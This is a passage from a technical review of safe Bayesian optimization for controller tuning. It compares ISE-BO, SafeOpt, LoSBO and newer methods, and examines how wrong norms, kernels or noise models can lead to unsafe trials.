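Like the first stage of StageOpt, ISE ignores reward. Hübotter and colleagues included it in their tests of safe optimization and called it "solely expansionist". Their method did better than ISE on a two-dimensional problem, which they attribute to its balance between expanding the safe region and searching within it.

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) add such a search in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Their learner, ISE-BO, also scores each certified point by how much information a trial there would give about the highest safe reward. This second score comes from max-value entropy search (MES), a method for optimization without a safety constraint. ISE-BO tries the certified point where the larger of the two scores is highest. It switches between enlarging the certified region and searching inside it, depending on which is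 expected to give more information. The comparison works best if reward and safety have similar scales, much as in SafeOpt.

The extension also supplies the missing result about reachable points, though only for a finite set of points. Since ISE has no Lipschitz constant, the reachable safe set needs a new rule for adding points at each step. Suppose the learner has narrowed its band to within $\varepsilon$ on either side of the prediction throughout the current set. The step adds every point that the learner would then certify whatever data it had collected, provided its band was valid. Bottero and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, ISE certifies this whole reachable set within $N_S N_\varepsilon$ trials, where $N_S$ is the total number of safe points. A second theorem covers a simplified version of ISE-BO and adds another $N_\varepsilon$ trials to reduce the uncertainty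 about the best point to $\varepsilon$.

As in SafeOpt's theorem, the factor $N_S$ accounts for the possibility that the region grows by only one point at a time. The formula for $N_\varepsilon$ still contains the exponential, and the target is harder to meet because the learner has to shrink $\beta_n\sigma_n$ instead of $\sigma_n$ alone. When $\beta_n$ grows as the safety guarantee requires, it is no longer obvious that any $N$ satisfies the condition. Bottero and colleagues plot an example in which one does, but they give no general proof. The journal version, by Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), keeps the claim that the method can learn the best reachable value to arbitrary precision.

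In the 2024 experiments, ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt on 50 random two-dimensional problems. MES restricted to certified points was competitive when reward and safety were the same function, because the edge of the safe region was then often a promising place to look for high rewards. When the two functions were independent, it did very badly, for the same reason that Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck in the SafeOpt experiments.

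ISE-BO had a clearer advantage on a one-dimensional function with a peak of about 11 to the left of the seed and one of about 18 far to the right. To reach the higher peak, the learner had to cross a stretch where the margin fell to about 0.7. ISE-BO first determined the value of the left peak, then gradually crossed this stretch. SafeOpt took longer if its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low, and the restricted version of MES sampled mostly at the left peak. ISE-BO also beat SafeOpt in four and six dimensions with uneven noise.

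Comparing the safe methods with unrestricted MES shows how much the constraint held them back in these tests. On the random problems, unrestricted MES found higher rewards than the best one that could be reached safely, but it made hundreds of times as many unsafe trials as ISE-BO. In a simulation of a pendulum on a rotating arm, the best safe setting was also the best overall, so the constraint could not worsen the final answer. ISE-BO and SafeOpt eventually found that setting, but unrestricted MES found it sooner because it could try any setting from the start.

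## Safety guarantees when the model's assumptions fail

Unsafe trials were more common than the learner's model allowed, both with ISE on the cart and pole and with the trajectory checks on the fuel-injection problem. Neither result contradicts the theorems, which assume that the learner's model is right. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with a wrong model and asked whether a user could know enough to set the model up correctly.

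SafeOpt's proof assumes a seed that is safe, a bound $R$ on the noise, a kernel whose family of functions contains the safety function $f$, and a bound $B$ on the norm of $f$ in that family. An engineer can often check the seed and the noise by running a machine at its usual settings. The kernel and the norm bound are harder to check because they describe $f$ everywhere, including where nobody has measured it.

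### How the norm sets the width of the band

A kernel's family consists of sums of bumps, and limits of such sums. Each bump has the shape of the kernel $k$ and its own centre $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i), \qquad \|f\|^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

If $k(x,x) = 1$, a function with a single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10, and so does a function with two distant bumps of heights 6 and 8.

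The confidence band is $\mu_n(x) \pm \beta_n\sigma_n(x)$. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula for $\beta_n$ contains the maximum information gain, which is awkward to compute, so Fiedler and colleagues use a version that the learner can calculate from its own data. If the model's noise variance $\lambda$ is at most 1, it is

$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I + \frac{K_n}{\lambda}\Big) + 2\ln\frac1\delta},$$

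where $K_n$ contains the kernel values between the points tried so far. (The paper also prints a version that counts the determinant term twice, which only widens the band.)

The square-root term accounts for noise, and $B$ accounts for the parts of $f$ that the learner has not observed. Suppose $f$ has a dip of depth 10 far from every point the learner has tried. The model predicts a value near 0 there, with $\sigma_n$ close to 1. A band of $\pm 10\sigma_n$ just reaches the bottom of the dip, but a band of $\pm 2\sigma_n$ misses it by 8. If the threshold were $h = -3$, a learner using the narrower band would certify the bottom of the dip as safe. More precise measurements elsewhere would not help. Any constant smaller than $B$ excludes some function that the assumptions allow, so the proof no longer holds.

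Users choose a constant anyway because the correct band is so wide. With $B = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, the formula gives $\beta_1 = 13.7$ and a band of $\pm 1.37$ at the seed after one trial there. With the constant 2, the band is $\pm 0.20$. The learner would need about 50 trials at the seed to make the correct band that narrow. Much of this width comes from the formula rather than the problem, since an ordinary 99% interval around the average of 50 readings would be only $\pm 0.04$.

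According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of used a shortcut for $\beta$, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most applications still set $\beta$ to a value such as 2 or 3.

### How often the shortcuts lead to unsafe trials

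Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band by itself. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. With $\beta = 2$, the function left the band at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average (4,453). Most functions must therefore have left the band either almost always or almost never, which means that failure depends mainly on the function and much less on the noise. The team checked the band over a range four times as wide as the range the data came from, so many of the failures may have been far from any measurement.

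They then ran SafeOpt on 100 functions of this kind, 10,000 times each, with 20 trials per run. Performance in the table is the height of the learner's final choice above the threshold, as a percentage of the highest possible. The last row shows LoSBO, their alternative to SafeOpt.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
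| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

In the paper, the worst of the 100 functions had 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, about seven times the average. The worst function matters more than the average because SafeOpt's guarantee limits the failure rate to at most $\delta$ for every function that meets its assumptions. With $B = 2.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the average failure rate of 0.86% is below $\delta$, but the worst function has an unsafe trial in more than one run in eight.

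With the correct norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs, although $\delta$ allowed 1%. But using the correct norm also kept nearly a third of the runs from starting and made the final choice about 6 percentage points worse than with the constant. A user who is unsure of the norm can't simply pick a large value, because doubling it to 20 stopped two thirds of the runs at the outset.

### When the kernel is wrong

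The norm depends on the kernel, so a wrong kernel makes even a carefully chosen $B$ wrong. The most important setting is usually the length scale, the distance over which values of $f$ stay similar. For the squared-exponential kernel, a bump of width $\ell$ has a norm of 1 if the model's length scale is also $\ell$. With a length scale of $1.4\ell$ its norm is 1.9, and from $\sqrt2\,\ell$ upwards it is infinite, so no value of $B$ is large enough. The norm is less sensitive to the length scale for the rougher Matérn kernels. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, quadrupling the length scale multiplies the norm by at most 8.

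Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with Matérn kernels, giving it the correct norm but a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but either is far above the guaranteed limit of 1%. A length scale five times too short hurt performance more than one too long. When the team generated functions with a Matérn kernel and modelled them with a squared-exponential kernel of the same length scale, performance hardly changed. They suspect that the right length scale matters more than the right type of kernel.

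*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) allows for a kernel that is only approximately right, provided the function stays within $\varepsilon$ of some member of the kernel's family. It adds $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/\lambda}$ to the width factor, where $N$ is the number of trials in the region. At a point that the learner keeps measuring, $\sigma_n$ falls roughly like $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$, so the band there stays wider by about $\varepsilon$ however long the run. The user still has to know $\varepsilon$ and $B$. The theorem bounds the loss of reward for a learner that may sample anywhere, so it does not guarantee safe sampling.

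### LoSBO: certifying from a slope and a noise bound

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no measurement is off by more than $E$. After a reading $y$ at a point $x$, the learner certifies every point $x'$ with

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

This is SafeOpt's rule, except that it uses $y - E$ instead of the lower edge of the band as the lowest possible value at $x$. If the seed is safe and both bounds are correct, the whole run is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

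The Gaussian process still chooses which certified point to try, as in SafeOpt. A wrong kernel or too narrow a band can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one. The user may refit the kernel or change $\beta$ freely during the run. Fiedler and colleagues used $\beta = 2$, the value that had made SafeOpt unsafe. They think this optimistic, narrow band explains why LoSBO outperformed SafeOpt even when SafeOpt had the correct norm.

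The noise bound $E$ still makes LoSBO somewhat conservative, because each certificate uses a single reading instead of an average. Repeating a trial helps only if the new reading is higher. For noise uniform between $-E$ and $E$, the highest of $n$ readings, minus $E$, is below the true value by $2E/(n+1)$ on average, which is $E$ after one trial and $0.2E$ after nine. If the noise rarely comes near $E$, because the user chose a loose bound or large errors are rare, the gap remains most of $E$ however often the learner repeats the trial.

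The user may also want to avoid false alarms. If a point is only just safe, noise can push its reading below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set $E$ to twice the true noise bound in their experiments. The true value at every newly certified point is then above the threshold by at least the noise bound, so no reading there can fall below the threshold. But the learner never tries the safe points closest to the threshold, so it misses the best point if that point is among them.

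These drawbacks were tiny in the experiments because the noise was at most 0.01 and the team set $L$ only 10% above the value calculated from the true function. A cautious guess at $L$ would shorten the steps, and the number of trials could grow in proportion to $L$, as in the one-dimensional mapping example. SafeOpt and LoSBO had equally good information in the comparison, but no real user would have it.

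Gaussian noise has no upper bound, so LoSBO's guarantee does not strictly apply to it. A user can still limit the risk by choosing the noise bound $E$ to suit the number of trials. Only readings that are too high are dangerous, so a total risk of 1% requires an $E$ of about 3.3 standard deviations for 20 trials and 4.3 for 1,000.

LoSBO also has no guarantee of finding the best reachable point. SafeOpt's convergence proof doesn't carry over, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, though they encountered none. LoSBO, like SafeOpt, needs a grid, so they added a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that separately searches each of the balls that make up the certified region. It did slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension, and they ran it on test functions with up to ten variables.

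### Is a slope easier to know than a norm?

A bound on a function's norm also bounds its slope, so a slope bound is in one sense the weaker assumption. For the squared-exponential kernel with length scale $\ell$, a function of norm $B$ has a slope of at most $B/\ell$, which would be about 71 in the SafeOpt experiments above. The reverse does not hold, since the function $|x|$ never has a slope above 1 but has an infinite norm under the same kernel because of its sharp corner.

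An engineer can also interpret a slope physically, for example as how much the temperature can rise if a valve opens by one more degree. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving the slope from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, and say that users must judge case by case whether the result is reliable. Fiedler et al. know of no similar way to derive the norm. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, for instance as an energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but none of these descriptions gives engineers a way to calculate it from what they ordinarily know, and it is unclear what even a very cautious value would be.

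A few safe measurements can show that a proposed bound on the norm or slope of $f$ is too low, but never that it is high enough, since $f$ may be steeper where the learner hasn't sampled. Estimating the steepest slope properly would require trials there before the learner could know they were safe.

Users therefore have to get the slope from outside the run, and other researchers are less confident that they can. Stenger and colleagues call finding the slope "not trivial" and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, find a slope easier to interpret than a norm but consider it just as unknown in most cases. LoSBO's main advantage is thus that users can discuss its assumption with someone who knows the machine.

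### Refitting the kernel during the run

Many practitioners avoid choosing the kernel's settings in advance. After every measurement, or every few, the learner picks the length scale and other settings that best fit the data so far. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer do this in their engine work. They accept Fiedler and colleagues' point that changing these settings strongly affects safety, particularly with few data, but describe refitting as the state of the art and, in their experience, "superior to fixing hyperparameters".

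The user then needs to know only the type of kernel and perhaps a plausible range for its settings. But no safe-sampling theorem covers this approach, and it can fail. If $f$ is nearly flat around the seed, the first few readings favor a long length scale, so the confidence band stays narrow far from the data and the learner certifies distant points as safe even if $f$ drops before reaching them. A fixed short length scale would have been slower but safer. Some schemes with proofs shorten the length scale during the run, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that these may sample unsafe points.

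Practitioners differ on whether to refit the kernel's settings or keep them fixed. For ordinary tuning, where a bad trial does no harm, Stenger and colleagues recommend refitting within plausible ranges. Only 16 of the 110 hardware studies they reviewed used safe exploration. Many of the safe methods they discuss fix the kernel's settings, most commonly with a Matérn-3/2 kernel and a short length scale. Even so, Wischnewski and co-workers reported safety violations and blamed wrong settings. Stenger and colleagues say that work is still needed to show, beyond laboratory demonstrations, how a user can determine $\beta$ and the kernel's settings before the run.

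The evidence that refitting works is mostly a high share of safe queries, as in the engine experiments. This does not answer the objection when a whole run must pass without a violation. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is a cautious method that does not guarantee hard limits will be respected.

### Repairs that replace one assumption with another

One group of researchers has tried to estimate the norm of $f$ instead of asking the user for it. Their learner generates random functions with known norms and uses them to calculate a value that should exceed the norm of $f$. *PACSBO* (2024) assumes that the random functions have a larger norm on average than $f$ does, which is close to assuming that the estimate is large enough. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), the estimate exceeds the true norm throughout the run with high probability,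 provided that the random functions come from the same source as $f$. The user no longer has to specify a norm but must know how to generate functions like $f$, and still needs the right kernel.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (December 2025) drops the assumption that large errors are as rare as in Gaussian noise, so the noise can have heavy tails or depend on the setting being tested. In every round, the learner draws artificial noise values from a distribution supplied by the user and takes the largest as its noise bound $\bar\varepsilon$. With one safety function and the paper's settings, it draws 71 values in the first round and 128 in the twentieth, which takes only computing time. The user must still know the noise distribution, the kernel, the exact norm and a safe seed.

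The new band also requires more trials. Its noise term adds up the squares of all the bounds so far, so it grows like $\bar\varepsilon\sqrt{n/\lambda}$. At a point that the learner measures $n$ times, $\sigma_n$ is about $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$, so the half-width of the band settles near $\bar\varepsilon$ instead of shrinking. The learner therefore can't certify a margin much smaller than the largest likely error by repeating trials, although it can with the usual formula.

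The safety proof has a weak step. It limits the chance that the noise exceeds its bound in each trial separately (to 10% in the experiments), then applies the same limit to the whole run. Over 20 independent trials, the chance that the noise stays within its bound every time could be as low as 12%. The band depends on the sum of the errors, so it may well hold more often than that.

In the paper's example with heavy-tailed noise, only the standard method made unsafe trials. But its noise parameter was set to 0.00001, when the typical error at a setting of 0.5 was about 0.1, while the new method used the true distribution. The example does show that a wrong noise model can lead to unsafe trials, which is a risk for both methods.

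The approach that Tokmak and colleagues published in April 2026 needs neither a norm nor a slope. The user chooses basic shapes and a distribution for their weights to define random functions that could plausibly be $f$. The learner generates many such functions, adjusts each to fit the data, and takes the range between their lowest and highest values at each point as its band. This works even for functions with sudden jumps. On a grid of 1,000 points, the standard theory required 21,338 functions for a band that fails with probability at most 10%. A refined method, which counts how many functions touch the edge of the band, needed a final sample of 674.

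The user must know the distribution itself, because the proof treats $f$ as one more draw from it after every trial. The proof also requires the noise distribution and a safe seed. The resulting guarantee protects the learner on average over the functions the distribution could produce, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee, if its assumptions hold, protects the learner for each individual function. The SafeOpt runs with $B = 2.5$ showed that a low average risk can hide a high risk for particular functions. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

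They tested the method on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, tuning two settings of its controller over 20 trials. By the end the pendulum swung much less, and no trial broke the limits on its angles. But the theorem allowed a 10% risk in each trial, so it guaranteed very little about the run as a whole. To keep the total risk below 5%, the learner would have to allow only 0.25% per trial. That takes roughly 40 times as many artificial functions and gives a wider band, so the learner would have explored more slowly.
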